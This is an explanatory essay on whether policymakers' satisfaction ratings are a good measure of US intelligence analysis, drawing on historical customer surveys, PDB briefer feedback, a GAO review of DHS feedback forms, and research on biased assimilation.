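# Policymaker satisfaction as a measure of intelligence, and the pull toward politicization

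## What is intelligence analysis, and why grade it by the reader's satisfaction?

Intelligence analysis turns collected information, such as intercepted calls, agents' reports and satellite photographs, into judgments that government officials can use. The written product is called finished intelligence, to distinguish it from the raw reports it draws on. Its readers are policymakers, the officials who use intelligence to make decisions or advise on them. The agencies often call these readers "customers" or "consumers", and for about half a century US agencies, like businesses, have asked them whether they are satisfied. A satisfaction rating is the reader's judgment of how well the intelligence served him or her, given as a survey score, an interview answer or a remark to the officer who delivers the morning briefing.

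Governments employ analysts to find out and interpret what decision makers cannot observe for themselves, such as another government's deliberations or an enemy's missiles. Martin's *AI and expertise*, an essay in the CIA's own journal, describes intelligence as decision makers delegating "their senses and sense-making". The FBI's *Intelligence Defined*, a short official explainer, defines intelligence as information refined until it is "useful to policymakers in making decisions". Because that definition includes usefulness to the reader, the reader seems the obvious person to ask whether a piece of intelligence is any good.

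In the United States the writers are mostly career analysts at the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the State Department's intelligence bureau and their sister agencies. Many of their assignments start with a request from the president, the president's aides or a major department, according to *The Intelligence Cycle*, a CIA primer. Their products vary widely in length and speed. The President's Daily Brief (PDB) goes every day to the president and a few senior officials. A National Intelligence Estimate takes far longer and gives the agencies' joint judgment on one large question. According to Treverton and Miles (2015) in *Unheeded Warning of War*, a senior officer settles the terms of reference for an estimate, a drafter writes it, and representatives of the agencies then go through the text line by line.

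The National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts under the Director of National Intelligence, runs that process and needs the agencies' cooperation. The CIA stopped co-authoring assessments with the council in 2025 and has only partly resumed, according to *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* (Banco and Landay, 2026).

Analysts do not recommend policy, but their judgments can affect major decisions. In January 2025 the White House asked the National Intelligence Council whether the Venezuelan government had directed a criminal gang, Tren de Aragua, to invade the United States. Curlee (2026), in *What They Want to Hear*, recalls sending that request from the National Security Council staff, and notes that its wording nearly matched the legal condition for using the Alien Enemies Act, a 1798 law that the government had last used in the Second World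 War to intern Japanese, German and Italian nationals. The answer would inform a decision about whether the United States could treat a group of migrants as enemy aliens. The intelligence council concluded that the gang had not come at the direction of Venezuela's president.

### Why it is hard to tell good analysis from bad

Sherman Kent, who directed the CIA office that wrote national estimates in the 1950s and 1960s, said the question outsiders asked him most was how often his analysts were right. "No question could be more legitimate—and none could be harder to answer," he said. Marchio's *How good is your batting average?* takes its title from Kent's baseball phrase for the question. Kent's deputy, Abbot Smith, had once thought he could answer it by going through the old papers and counting hits and misses. "I tried it, and it proved to be impossible," Smith reported in *On the Accuracy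 of National Intelligence Estimates*.

A British review shows why it is hard to grade intelligence by its accuracy. In 1951 the Joint Intelligence Committee, which writes assessments for the British government, went back over 36 of its own papers on communist intentions since 1947. The reviewers counted 25 as correct, three as incorrect and eight as "not yet proved incorrect" (Riehle, 2025, *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*). More than a fifth of the papers therefore could not yet be graded, and some perhaps never could be. In March 1950, for instance, the committee had judged a major war with the Soviet Union unlikely before 1952 but gave no end date for the period in which war might come, so the forecast could have applied to the rest of the Cold War.

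The reviewers also admitted that they had sometimes drafted "somewhat equivocally" and so left themselves a wide margin of error, which means that part of the score of 25 reflects cautious wording. The tally left out the committee's worst failures because it covered only forecasts that had been written. The committee had not forecast the Soviet blockade of Berlin in 1948 or North Korea's attack on the South in 1950.

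A good warning can also make itself look wrong. If analysts warn of an attack and the government mobilizes, the enemy may call off the attack, and the analysts then appear to have raised a false alarm. Riehle describes how General Martin Herem, who took command of Estonia's defense forces in 2018, told his intelligence chief, "Failure is written into your job description." People would blame intelligence for the alarm if the chief warned of war and mobilization deterred it, and for the silence if the chief gave no warning and war came.

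Secrecy also makes intelligence hard to grade. Analysts often cannot find out afterwards whether they read a foreign leader's intentions correctly, because foreign governments hide their decisions. The public sees a policy succeed but not the intelligence behind it, because the analysts' own government keeps their work secret. Libya's agreement to give up its weapons programs looked like a triumph of diplomacy, and few people knew about the six months of intelligence work that came before it.

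President Clinton's review of government performance, begun in 1993, recommended that the intelligence agencies become more responsive to their customers and continuously track those customers' needs. When the General Accounting Office, the auditing arm of Congress, tried to check whether they had, the Director of Central Intelligence refused to hand over the documents, saying that only certain congressional committees could oversee intelligence. The outcome has never become public, Riehle notes, so outsiders cannot tell whether the agencies carried out the recommendation.

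These troubles affect some kinds of analysis more than others. An estimate of a missile's range concerns a physical fact that someone can usually check eventually. A forecast of what a foreign leader will decide may have no answer at the time of writing, because the leader has not decided yet. Policymakers need help with both kinds of question, but the record of past accuracy is thinnest for the second.

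### Three tests of a good product

Agencies still have to grade their work. Riehle, who spent more than 30 years as a US government counterintelligence analyst, finds they have used three tests and thinks none is foolproof.

One test of analysis is whether it follows tradecraft standards, which require analysts to describe their sources, state their uncertainty, weigh alternatives, and argue clearly. In the United States, Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203) sets these standards, and evaluators score samples of finished intelligence against them. The great advantage of this test is that evaluators can apply it without waiting to see what happens. The weakness is that analysts can follow every rule and still be wrong, or be right about something that no policymaker cares about.

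Another test is accuracy, meaning whether the judgments matched what was true or what later happened. The difficulties above are severe enough that US evaluators normally leave accuracy out of their ICD 203 scores. Some people in the field also object to it on principle, and MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, has recorded several of their objections. One is that excellent analysis can produce a wrong forecast and poor analysis a right one. Another is that an early, shaky warning can help a policymaker more than a late, confident one. The second objection seems better because it concerns what the reader needs. The first is true of any single forecast but matters much less over a few hundred.

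The remaining test is whether the product made a difference to a decision maker. Riehle calls this "the ultimate question" and says it can be the hardest of the three to answer. A policymaker draws on many sources and often could not say which of them was decisive. Riehle once sent a paper to a reader and, a few days later, saw an operation that followed the paper's line exactly. The reader gave no feedback, and Riehle never found out whether the two were connected.

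An agency that cannot observe a decision from the inside can at least ask the person who made it whether the intelligence was satisfactory. US agencies attach feedback forms to their products and ask whether the product was timely, whether it met the reader's needs and whether the reader used it in a decision. Briefers watch readers' faces and carry questions back to the analysts. Defense intelligence officers interview senior readers once a year. All of this takes much less work than reconstructing a decision, and the answer comes back in days or months, while a forecast may take years to resolve. Satisfaction ratings are therefore a practical stand-in for testing whether the intelligence made a difference. It is unclear how good a stand-in they are, because few readers return the forms, and those who do tend to be either delighted or annoyed.

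There is a serious argument for caring about the reader's reaction. Benjamin Gilad, who trains corporate intelligence analysts, made it in *When the Consumer of Intelligence is a CEO, Does it Matter?* (The Strategy Bridge, 2020), where he asked the heads of the intelligence agencies, "without impact, what is your value?" An accurate report that changes nothing wastes public money. But in the same article, Gilad concludes from surveys of corporate analysts that feedback may reflect an executive's use of a report more closely than the report's rigor, and that it works well only when analyst and executive share an agenda.

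### Liking, usefulness, use and better decisions

People who talk about satisfied customers tend to confuse four things. Suppose an official preparing for trade talks receives a memo about the other side's negotiators. The official may like the memo because it is short, well written and agrees with what he or she already believed. The official may find it useful because it answers a question he or she had that morning. The official may use it, say by changing the opening offer. And the official may make a better decision because of it, if the new offer is wiser than the one he or she would have made without the memo.

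The evidence gets weaker as we move from liking to usefulness, use, and better decisions. Liking is apparent at once, and the reader is the best authority on it. Evidence of usefulness still comes mostly from the reader. Use can leave a written record, and from 1955 into the 1960s the CIA compiled quarterly lists of the estimates that had fed into national security policy. Even these records are hard to interpret. In one list, the CIA credited a July 1958 estimate, on how the communist and free worlds would react if the United States used nuclear weapons in a limited war, with shaping a policy paper dated May 1958. Riehle supposes that the CIA must have briefed from a draft. Judging whether intelligence led to better decisions requires a comparison with what the official would have done without it, which nobody can observe. A rating captures liking and perceived usefulness, and sometimes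 the reader's own account of use, but it cannot measure better decisions, which are the reason for having intelligence agencies.

The October 1990 US estimate on Yugoslavia was good analysis that did not satisfy its readers. Analysts judged that the country would cease to function as a federal state within one year and would probably dissolve within two. They expected "intractable and bitter" violence, in a passage that the State Department's *The Breakup of Yugoslavia, 1990–1992* reproduces, and thought the United States and its allies could do little to hold the country together. The revolt they feared in Kosovo did not break out then, and they misjudged how fast civil war would come. Treverton and Miles still find the judgments remarkably accurate overall, and Riehle thinks the estimate would have scored well on most of today's tradecraft standards.

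The estimate's senior readers did not like it. Marten van Heuven, the intelligence officer who commissioned it, recalled that it found some resonance among working-level officials in the State Department's European bureau, but that people at the policy level called it overblown and "greeted with disdain" its message. Nor did they find it useful. One policymaker told Treverton and Miles that it confirmed what he or she already knew and offered no course of action with bearable consequences. It had no apparent effect on policy. A satisfaction survey of that group in late 1990 would presumably have recorded a failure. It is impossible to know whether they would have made better decisions by heeding the estimate, especially because it identified so little for the United States to do.

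The readers were partly right. The estimate did not assess what the breakup would mean for US interests or explore any policy options. Van Heuven replied that the estimate was not meant to measure policy, and that adding more issues would probably have kept the agencies from agreeing unanimously. Both positions are reasonable. But a low satisfaction score doesn't show whether the analysis lacked something the reader needed or said something the reader didn't want to hear.

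The drafting history is more worrying. The first drafter had concluded that the Yugoslavs would "muddle through" because collapse was too dark for them to allow. Van Heuven, who had since visited Belgrade, was not persuaded and gave the job to someone else. According to an intelligence official who took part, the State Department believed that Yugoslavia would survive and become a democracy under American guidance. So the published version, which was largely right, contradicted important readers who shared the discarded draft's mistaken view. Nobody asked those readers to rate both versions, but it is hard to believe they would have rated the published one higher.

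Nothing suggests that the first drafter was trying to please anyone. If the drafter had chosen the milder conclusion because the State Department preferred it, that would have been politicization, which means letting policy or political preferences, instead of evidence, shape intelligence judgments. Officials and scholars argue about where the boundaries of politicization lie, but most would agree that such a case counts. Agencies have good reason to ask readers what they think of the work, since analysts who never hear back can spend years on work that helps nobody. The question is whether an agency can use the answers to make its work more useful without also learning to please its readers.

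## How have agencies measured policymaker satisfaction, and what did they find?

In the last five months of 1977, staff of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that reviews federal spending, asked 96 officials in Washington what they thought of the intelligence they were getting. Members of Congress and others had been criticizing the agencies' analysis, and OMB wanted to hear from the people who used it. OMB presented the answers in a secret report, *Intelligence Production and Customer Satisfaction*, in May 1978.

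### Ninety-six interviews

One or two interviewers met each official for about an hour. They had sent a list of questions several days earlier. Some asked which information the official would pay to get faster or more accurately, what he or she would give up first if the supply had to shrink, and whether he or she knew of any checks on whether past intelligence had been right. Questions like these make officials weigh intelligence against something else, which a satisfaction scale doesn't do. But the interviewers let each conversation follow the official's interests, so they came away with summaries of opinion and rough proportions rather than scores that a later survey could repeat.

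The intelligence agencies strongly influenced who was interviewed. OMB picked the offices that intelligence personnel mentioned most often as major customers. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) arranged about a third of the interviews, and one of its representatives took part in those. Officials may have been more polite with a DIA representative in the room. More than half of the 96 interviewees worked for the Defense Department, 19 for the State Department and nine for the National Security Council staff. The interviewers did not talk to ambassadors, field commanders or weapons engineers, and nearly all the interviewees had clearances for highly restricted material. OMB reasoned that people without those advantages were probably worse served, and treated its results as "an approximate upper bound in performance".

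Even within this favored group, opinions varied widely. Slightly over 10 percent of the officials, or about ten people, were highly critical, and some of them called intelligence "a disaster area". They complained that the agencies ignored repeated requests and that analysts refused to speculate for fear of being wrong. Slightly over 5 percent, or about five people, were full of praise. The remaining 80 to 85 percent fell in between.

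The admirers pointed to tight budgets, closed foreign societies and the fact that some things cannot be known, and concluded that the agencies did surprisingly well given these limits. The critics made no such allowances. An admirer and a critic might therefore have rated the same paper quite differently, because the admirer judged it against what was possible and the critic against what he or she needed.

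Satisfaction varied with the subject and with how much the official already knew, but OMB found it highest among officials who had close personal relationships with analysts. Its two examples were the military's Joint Staff, which dealt constantly with the DIA, and the working group on the SALT arms talks with the Soviet Union. Officials said talking to an analyst was the quickest way to get information that fit their problem, and often the only way to learn what else was available.

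That second benefit was real, because the agencies had no good index of their own work. OMB's staff knew only a little about what the agencies produced, yet in every organization they visited they told some officials about products that those officials had never heard of and later found useful. Most of these products covered topics on which officials had said they needed better intelligence. An official could therefore be dissatisfied over the lack of a paper that already existed. OMB concluded that if readers weren't seeing existing products, it was unclear how much weight the opinions they gave in its survey should have in decisions about money.

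We can't tell from the interviews how much of the satisfaction came from better information and how much from the relationship itself. People tend to think well of work by someone they know and like. The SALT group also worked on Soviet nuclear forces, which the agencies covered better than almost anything else, so its members might have been satisfied without ever meeting an analyst.

The interviewers also tried to find out whether intelligence had affected any decisions. A few officials could name cases, such as foiling assassination plots against foreign leaders or choosing routes for reconnaissance aircraft. Most said they used intelligence simply "to know" the situation, or passed it on in background papers for someone else. Many had no way to tell whether it had influenced a decision. OMB concluded that satisfaction showed the agencies were doing something useful but was little help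 in deciding how much to spend on them.

The list of questions covered biases in the product, and one Pentagon official noted that the agencies occasionally issued a product "tailored to agree with the views of a customer". This was one remark in 96 interviews, and the report gives no example, but it came from the kind of reader such tailoring is meant to please.

### The Carter and Reagan officials

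The agencies' own Intelligence Producers' Council put fixed questions to more senior people in two surveys, one of 133 Carter administration officials in 1980 and one of 234 Reagan administration officials in 1988. The second group held posts at deputy assistant secretary or above, and included Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's former secretary of defense, and Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve. An intelligence officer compared the two sets of answers in *Surveying Intelligence Consumers* (1989), published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, and thought the readers had in effect given the agencies a "gentleman's B-".

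Both surveys asked officials how useful they found five kinds of information, but the answer choices differed. The 1980 survey offered two favorable answers ("very useful" and "fairly useful") and two unfavorable ones ("not particularly useful" and "not useful"). The 1988 survey offered three favorable answers ("essential", "very useful" and "somewhat useful") and only one unfavorable answer ("of no use"). An official with the same lukewarm opinion might therefore have given an unfavorable answer in 1980 and a favorable one in 1988.

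To make the surveys comparable, the author counted half of the "somewhat useful" answers from 1988 as "useful" and half as "not very useful." Officials who had not received a type of information, or who skipped the question, went into a separate group. The resulting figures are below. The last column gives the share of Reagan officials who spent at least an hour a week on each type of information.

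| Type of information | Useful, 1980 | Useful, 1988 | An hour a week or more, 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current intelligence, such as daily summaries | 84% | 78% | 67% |
| In-depth studies and estimates | 72% | 74% | 39% |
| Newspapers, academic work and other outside sources | 71% | 73% | 63% |
| Basic facts, such as biographies and troop lists | 75% | 70% | 38% |
| Raw reports, such as embassy cables | 66% | 66% | 50% |

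Splitting the "somewhat useful" answers evenly was a sensible guess, and the published figures limit how much it can matter. In 1988 the author classed 12 percent of officials as finding current intelligence not very useful. That figure includes half of the "somewhat useful" answers, so the half cannot be larger than 12 points. Counting all of those answers as useful would raise the figure for current intelligence from 78 percent to at most 90, and counting none of them would lower it to no less than 66. The Carter figure of 84 falls within that range, so the surveys can't show whether officials' opinion of current intelligence rose or fell between the two administrations.

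The comparison between types of information is more reliable. The author reports that the findings within each survey were the same on its original scale, and advises readers to ignore gaps of less than ten points because the samples were small. By that rule, Reagan officials found finished intelligence about as useful as newspapers and other outside sources. The White House was an exception, with nearly 90 percent of its officials calling both current intelligence and in-depth studies useful, but the survey included only 19 of them.

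Officials rated in-depth studies as highly as newspapers for usefulness, but far fewer spent an hour a week reading them. The author's explanation is that senior officials fear knowing less about today's problem than their rivals do, so they read whatever is newest, even though they find the longer studies just as useful when they get to them. That is plausible, but some officials may also have called the studies useful because saying so is much easier than finding an hour to read them.

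The 1988 survey then asked how satisfied officials were with three kinds of intelligence.

| Kind of intelligence, 1988 | Very satisfied | Satisfied | Dissatisfied | Very dissatisfied | Called it essential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World affairs in general | 24% | 69% | 6% | 1% | 8% |
| The official's own area | 28% | 61% | 10% | 1% | 71% |
| Support to decisions | 9% | 64% | 21% | 6% | 15% |

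Seven percent of officials were dissatisfied with general background, 11 percent with intelligence on their own area, and 27 percent with support to decisions. The author considered the last figure the survey's most serious finding and doubted that the other 73 percent were all that happy. Only 9 percent were very satisfied, and the author thought many of the rest were giving "at best a soft endorsement".

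The last row of the table, "Support to decisions", is hard to interpret. The label is the author's. Officials were asked about information that "addresses policy objectives of the current administration", wording the author concedes could have been clearer. As with the Yugoslavia estimate, a low rating could mean either that the analysis lacked something the official needed or that it brought unwelcome news, and neither survey collected reasons. The author thinks the first explanation accounts for much of the discontent, and other answers in the survey support this. But the author also writes that some of it "probably reflects unhappiness with the judgments provided by intelligence", and the size of that part can't be determined from the 27 percent.

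Dissatisfaction with support to decisions also varied widely by department. It was 7 percent among officials at the mostly economic agencies, 17 percent at the White House (about three people), 30 percent at the Defense Department and 38 percent at the State Department. Nearly half of the 1988 respondents worked at Defense, compared with about a third in 1980, while the share from the economic agencies fell from 28 percent to 15. With the 1980 mix of departments, the same answers would have given an overall figure of about 24 percent instead of 27. The difference is small, but it shows that the overall figure depends partly on who is surveyed.

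The Carter officials seem to have had similar complaints. Over 40 percent said they received too little analysis written to support policy options or planning, and more than half rated the quality of what they did receive as only "fair" or "poor". The questions and answer choices were different, so the drop from over 50 percent unhappy to 27 percent doesn't show an improvement. The similar complaints do suggest that the weakness was not peculiar to one administration.

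### What the officials asked for

At the end of the 1988 form, officials could write how the agencies might improve. Nearly half asked for better service. They wanted the agencies to respond to their specific needs, to answer faster, to make it easier to place a request, or to keep in closer personal touch. One called for "a rifle rather than a shotgun approach". Roughly 15 percent thought the content or quality of the intelligence needed to improve, and 5 percent wrote that they were satisfied.

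The gap between a half and 15 percent comes partly from how the author grouped the requests. The first group combined several different requests, and some of them could have gone into the second, since an analysis that misses the reader's question is arguably a poor analysis. But the gap is too large for the grouping alone to explain. It probably also reflects what readers can notice, since an official knows at once that a paper is late but may never find out that it was wrong.

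Other answers supported the complaint about service. Roughly 30 percent of the Reagan officials said they sometimes asked for intelligence and either never got it or got it too late to use, as did more than half of those at the White House. Fewer than half of the officials always sought intelligence before acting, although nearly all believed it might have helped. When they didn't seek it, the usual reason was lack of time.

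Many of these officials were rating intelligence that their staffs had already screened or edited. Over 80 percent of the Carter group said that their personal staffs screened some or all of their intelligence, and nearly 65 percent of the Reagan group said that staff summarized or edited some or all of it. The author attributes the apparent drop to a narrower question. Staff most often edited to shorten the text and remove irrelevant material, but half of the officials also said that their staff edited intelligence "to identify or emphasize support for current policy concerns". That could mean that an aide moved the relevant paragraph to the top, or that an aide brought out whatever helped the boss's case. In the second case, the official would be expressing satisfaction with a version that an aide had already made more agreeable.

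The article ends with advice to the agencies to spend more effort on what readers want, along with a short list of the risks.

### Briefers, readership counts and requests

A survey every eight years does little to help an analyst decide what to write tomorrow. The agencies have had much faster feedback from their most important readers, because the briefers who deliver the President's Daily Brief (PDB) report back those readers' reactions.

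Treverton (2013), in *First Callers*, describes how the PDB's staff used readers' reactions in about 1995. The staff met early in the morning on the day before an issue was due, when most of the briefers had returned from that day's rounds. They asked the briefers whether readers had raised any questions or wanted more on some subject. They compared the answers with the latest secret reporting and the morning's newspapers, then began to pick the next day's items, so a reader's frown or question could affect what the president read the next morning.

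Treverton writes that if the President's Daily Brief (PDB) is the crown jewel of intelligence, feedback from its briefers is "the crown jewel of knowledge about the policy agenda". While the CIA controlled the PDB, it guarded that knowledge closely, even from the other agencies. Treverton wants the agencies to use the feedback systematically in setting their priorities, but warns that some of the keenest readers have pet issues. The readership is also tiny, with about half a dozen officials receiving the PDB under George H.W. Bush and up to two dozen under Bill Clinton.

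It is hard to tell from the briefers' reports, as from the 1977 interviews, how much of an official's satisfaction was due to the analysis. Officials in all three administrations that Treverton studied valued the briefers at least as much as the document. James Steinberg, Clinton's deputy national security adviser, said the relationship with the briefer was the most satisfying part because it let officials explain what they cared about and follow up.

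In George W. Bush's second term, the White House added sessions called "deep dives", in which the president questioned the analysts who had written a paper. About a hundred had taken place by September 2008. Thomas Fingar, who oversaw analysis for the Director of National Intelligence, judged that fewer than five of them "really didn't work", though he was counting from memory and was responsible for the product he was judging. He saw no pattern in the failures and suggested that the analyst might have prepared badly, the topic might have been unsuitable, or "the president had a stomachache". A single reader's reactions can therefore reflect things unrelated to the quality of the analysis.

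Lieberthal (2009), in *Getting Analysis Right*, drew on extensive interviews with officials and analysts and on experience as a White House adviser on Asia. According to Lieberthal, President Bush's great interest in the PDB unintentionally drew analysts away from deeper research and toward the latest eye-catching secret reports. Lieberthal also urged the agencies to set up regular meetings where policymakers would comment on recent papers and discuss what they would need next, a step that was still a recommendation more than 30 years after the budget office's interviews.

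Below the level of the PDB, analysts get much less feedback. In *Feedback Driven Decisions and the Evolution of Intelligence Analysis*, published in The Strategy Bridge in 2020, Brian Holmes, a dean at the National Intelligence University, which trains US intelligence officers, writes that customers commonly reply "Read with interest", which he calls better than nothing. Agencies can now count how many people open a report online, but Holmes points out that they have far fewer ways to find out what it did for the customer. The counts he describes are also of people within the intelligence agencies, so a report with thousands of readers may have been popular mainly among other analysts.

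Agencies also treat the number of requests as a sign of satisfaction. From 2010 to 2012, Holmes led a DIA branch whose staff counted the formal requests for analysis each year, and the total kept rising at a rate that alarmed managers. Holmes writes that most people would assume dissatisfied customers ask for less. But Holmes also mentions that the law requires officials who buy new weapons to include intelligence on threats when they justify the expense. Those officials will keep asking whether or not they liked the last report.

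Requests may be better evidence of which types of product readers want. In 1988 and 1989, course organizers at the CIA collected estimates from 95 branch chiefs and experienced analysts. *Surveying Intelligence Consumers* reports that, by these estimates, more than 80 percent of spoken briefings and more than 60 percent of short memos answered a request, compared with 20 percent of the long bound studies and 10 percent of items for the PDB and its sister daily. Yet analysts spent about 10 percent of their effort on briefings and nearly half on the bound studies and the two dailies. The paper concludes that the agency was producing too much of what its readers wanted least. For the dailies, at least, the inference is weak, because people seldom request a publication they already receive every day.

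Holmes wanted the agencies to collect ratings more like those businesses use, so that an analyst might learn that "82% of the Under Secretaries rated the product insightful". In 2020 the US intelligence agencies had no standard customer rating of this kind.

### Satisfaction as an official target

Outsiders have seen few of these results, and most of those only after a long delay. The budget office's report was secret until 2005, and the released copy is still missing some passages. The article on the Carter and Reagan surveys was confidential until 2019.

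Many readers of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) intelligence office's products are police officers and other local officials outside the federal government. A 2007 law requires the department to give state, local and tribal readers a way to comment on its intelligence, and to report their comments to Congress every year. The office therefore attaches a voluntary questionnaire to its finished products. Readers rate the product's usefulness, relevance, timeliness and responsiveness on five-point scales, tick boxes to show how they might use it, and can add remarks.

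One of the office's 13 official performance measures comes from these forms. In fiscal year 2022, 89 percent of the people who answered were "very satisfied" or "somewhat satisfied" with the usefulness of the product they rated. The measure's official definition, however, is the percentage of products that customers rate satisfactory and useful. The difference matters if most of the forms are about a few popular reports, because those reports would dominate a percentage of answers but not a percentage of products.

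The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the congressional auditor that the Director of Central Intelligence had once turned away, examined this system. GAO's *Homeland Security* (2023) includes interviews with some of the office's customers, whose answers seemed much less favorable than the 89 percent figure. The office wants its products to be "actionable", meaning that readers can act on them. Only three of the eight DHS components that GAO interviewed indicated that the products were actionable, and none of the seven state and local agencies did. One police customer suggested that the office did not write with front-line personnel in mind, and another that the products were not specific to its area. Officials from private industry complained of receiving information that they already had from other agencies or could not share because it was classified.

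The interviews don't prove the 89 percent wrong, because GAO spoke to a small group it had selected itself and warned that their views could not be taken to represent everyone's. A police chief may well find a report useful as background without being able to act on it. But few readers return such forms, and this one covered only the product it came with, not what they would have preferred to read instead. Two of the office's five analytic centers told GAO that the written remarks taught them useful things about their customers, but the office had never checked whether the forms as a whole helped its analysts understand what readers wanted.

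The office had also stopped reporting to Congress, after sending a report every year from 2010 to 2017. Officials told GAO that nobody had assigned them the task. For several years, the office kept collecting ratings and using them to measure its own performance, but it did not send the congressional committees the information they were supposed to get about what readers thought and what it had changed in response.

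The office has since sent Congress a report on the 2023 feedback, in March 2024, added a question about readers' information needs to the forms, and hired people for a new Feedback Branch. In June 2025 it was still working with the department's scientists on how to get more and better feedback from its customers. GAO continued to list its recommendation on the subject as only partly addressed.

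## Does a satisfied policymaker mean the analysis was good?

A policymaker is the best judge of some qualities of an intelligence report. Only the official knows which decisions are coming up this week, so only the official can say whether a report dealt with them and arrived in time. Some of the 96 officials whom OMB interviewed in 1977 made useful complaints that the agencies could hardly have heard from anyone but their readers. Pentagon officials who oversaw weapons research said that the information in many publications was one to two years old when it reached them. Staff in the armed services' headquarters had to rework the figures they received, for instance to make repair times for enemy and American tanks comparable.

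Readers can also tell whether a report is clear and pleasant to read. *Surveying Intelligence Consumers* suggests that readability may be part of why Reagan officials found newspapers as useful as finished intelligence. Newspapers tend to be conversational and full of anecdotes and personalities, while finished intelligence is denser and more abstract. A busy official can sensibly prefer the newspaper's style, but that preference has nothing to do with which account is right.

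Officials are in a much worse position to judge whether a report is right or what its writers left out. OMB reported that a typical comment was "I wouldn't know what I'm not getting." The agencies issued some reports in several versions at different levels of secrecy, and some officials learned of a fuller version only through dealings with people in other offices. One official had recently found three cases in three months in which the reports that reached his organization left out significant intercepted communications. Before finding them, he might well have called the reports satisfactory.

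Even an official who sees everything can't check a forecast on the day it arrives. In *Tensions in Analyst-Policymaker Relations*, a paper written for the CIA's Sherman Kent Center shortly before the 2003 Iraq war, Davis separates known facts, such as what Saddam Hussein said on television yesterday, from things nobody can know yet, such as what he will do next. Officials rarely dispute the facts, but they insist on making the final judgment about the unknowns themselves. An official who rates a forecast is therefore largely comparing the analyst's guess with his or her own.

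Davis finds that the worst disputes are over questions that have an answer neither side fully knows, such as whether Saddam had helped al-Qaeda. In these disputes, officials can raise or lower the standard of proof to suit their plans. When an analyst reported reliable evidence against one administration's initiative, an official replied that it would not win a murder conviction in an American court. Paul Wolfowitz, then deputy secretary of defense, was impatient with analysts who said they had no evidence, and objected that policymaking is not a "court of law". These were different people in different disputes, and Davis thinks that much of what such critics ask for is reasonable. But if officials change the standard of proof depending on the conclusion, that standard is a poor basis for grading the analysis.

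### Failures that few readers minded

OMB's interviews with officials suggest that their satisfaction did not depend heavily on accuracy. By 1977 critics were blaming the agencies for well-known failures to anticipate the 1973 Middle East war, the Indian and South African nuclear programs, and several Soviet weapons. OMB found it "very surprising" that very few of the officials were seriously concerned about such errors. The officials explained that the missing information had not affected US decisions "to any serious degree".

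They may have been right. A warning helps only if someone can act on it, and these officials knew better than their critics what they had been deciding at the time. Pentagon force planners told OMB about chronic trouble with forecasts, including repeated mistakes about a new generation of Soviet attack submarine, but at least one of them said this had not really affected any decisions. That is believable, because someone planning a fleet for the next 15 years may not care much whether a submarine appears two years early or late. Officials at the arms control agency also doubted that anyone could have anticipated South Africa's nuclear programs. If they were right, it would have been unfair to mark the agencies down for failing to do so.

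The Middle East war is harder to dismiss. Within three weeks of the Egyptian and Syrian attack, the United States had flown arms to Israel and put its forces on worldwide alert, and Arab oil producers had begun an embargo. A week's notice would very likely have changed at least one of the American decisions. The officials were also poor judges of whether a warning would have mattered. Many could not say whether intelligence they had received affected a decision, and the effect of intelligence they never received is even harder to judge. An early warning might have led to a decision that nobody otherwise considered, so officials would not have thought of it when judging what the warning could have changed.

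On either view, satisfaction was a poor guide to accuracy. If the errors were harmless, officials were rating how useful the intelligence was, and the agencies could fail to foresee a war without losing officials' approval. The ratings did not reflect the errors even if they did matter. OMB expected more and better intelligence to make readers more satisfied, but it could not tell whether the rest of the government would work any better, so it found satisfaction of little help in setting budgets.

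### Why better-informed readers were less satisfied

Officials tended to be less satisfied if they had experience in a subject or good information about the equivalent American forces or policies. OMB attributed this to higher expectations. Officials who needed projections of the future were also less satisfied than those who followed current events, and those designing a response to a foreign development were less satisfied than those who wanted background.

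Perhaps experts were less satisfied because they noticed flaws that others missed. A few of the most critical officials said many reports on conventional forces did not "bear up well under close scrutiny". One believed many other readers probably did not realize how little some analysts knew. If that official was right, some others in the survey were satisfied because they overestimated what some analysts knew.

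But experts also ask harder questions. Officials who worked on nuclear forces mainly wanted trends in a few key numbers, such as the number and accuracy of Soviet missiles. Nine of the intelligence director's top 12 priorities concerned this subject, and these officials were generally very satisfied. Officials who worked on conventional forces wanted to know how Soviet-bloc armies would fight, resupply and repair their equipment in a war that had never happened, and they were only partially satisfied. An analyst of conventional forces could do better work than an analyst of nuclear forces and still get a lower rating.

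The DIA was the main source of intelligence for two Pentagon offices, the Joint Staff and the Office of Net Assessment. Opinions ran from almost full satisfaction to "delight" in the Joint Staff, but only from dissatisfaction to partial satisfaction in Net Assessment, which compared the strengths and weaknesses of opposing forces. DIA analysts took part in the Joint Staff's studies and had offices nearby, while Net Assessment had asked for years for the analyses it most needed and had seen few improvements. The gap probably had more to do with which subjects the DIA covered and how closely it worked with each office than with whether its judgments were correct. An agency could raise its average rating just by dropping the customers with the hardest questions.

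An expert's dissatisfaction doesn't prove that a report is wrong either. Davis warns analysts that the more they know about a subject, the more they may have to unlearn when something unprecedented happens. His examples are the collapse of the Soviet Union and the reunification of Germany, which experts inside and outside the government had once thought unlikely. An expert reader who shared that view might have given a low rating to an accurate forecast of either event.

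### Do people rate evidence higher when it agrees with them?

Psychologists have tested this by showing people similar research with different results. In the best-known experiment, described in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (1979), Lord, Ross and Lepper gave two invented studies to 48 Stanford students, half of them firm supporters of the death penalty and half firm opponents. One study concluded that executions deter murder, and the other that they do not. The studies used different methods, and the researchers varied which method went with which conclusion so that neither conclusion always had the better method. Students read each study's methods and the criticisms of it, then rated how well it was conducted on a scale from −8 to 8.

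*Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2020) repeated the experiment online in 2014 with 118 people. The average ratings from both experiments are below.

| Conclusion of the study | Supporters, 1979 | Opponents, 1979 | Supporters, 2014 | Opponents, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executions deter murder | 1.5 | −2.1 | 4.0 | −0.6 |
| Executions do not deter murder | −1.6 | −0.3 | 0.8 | 2.3 |

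Both times, each side rated the study it agreed with as better done, by roughly two to three points. The opponents in 1979 had a low opinion of both studies, but they rated the one they agreed with higher.

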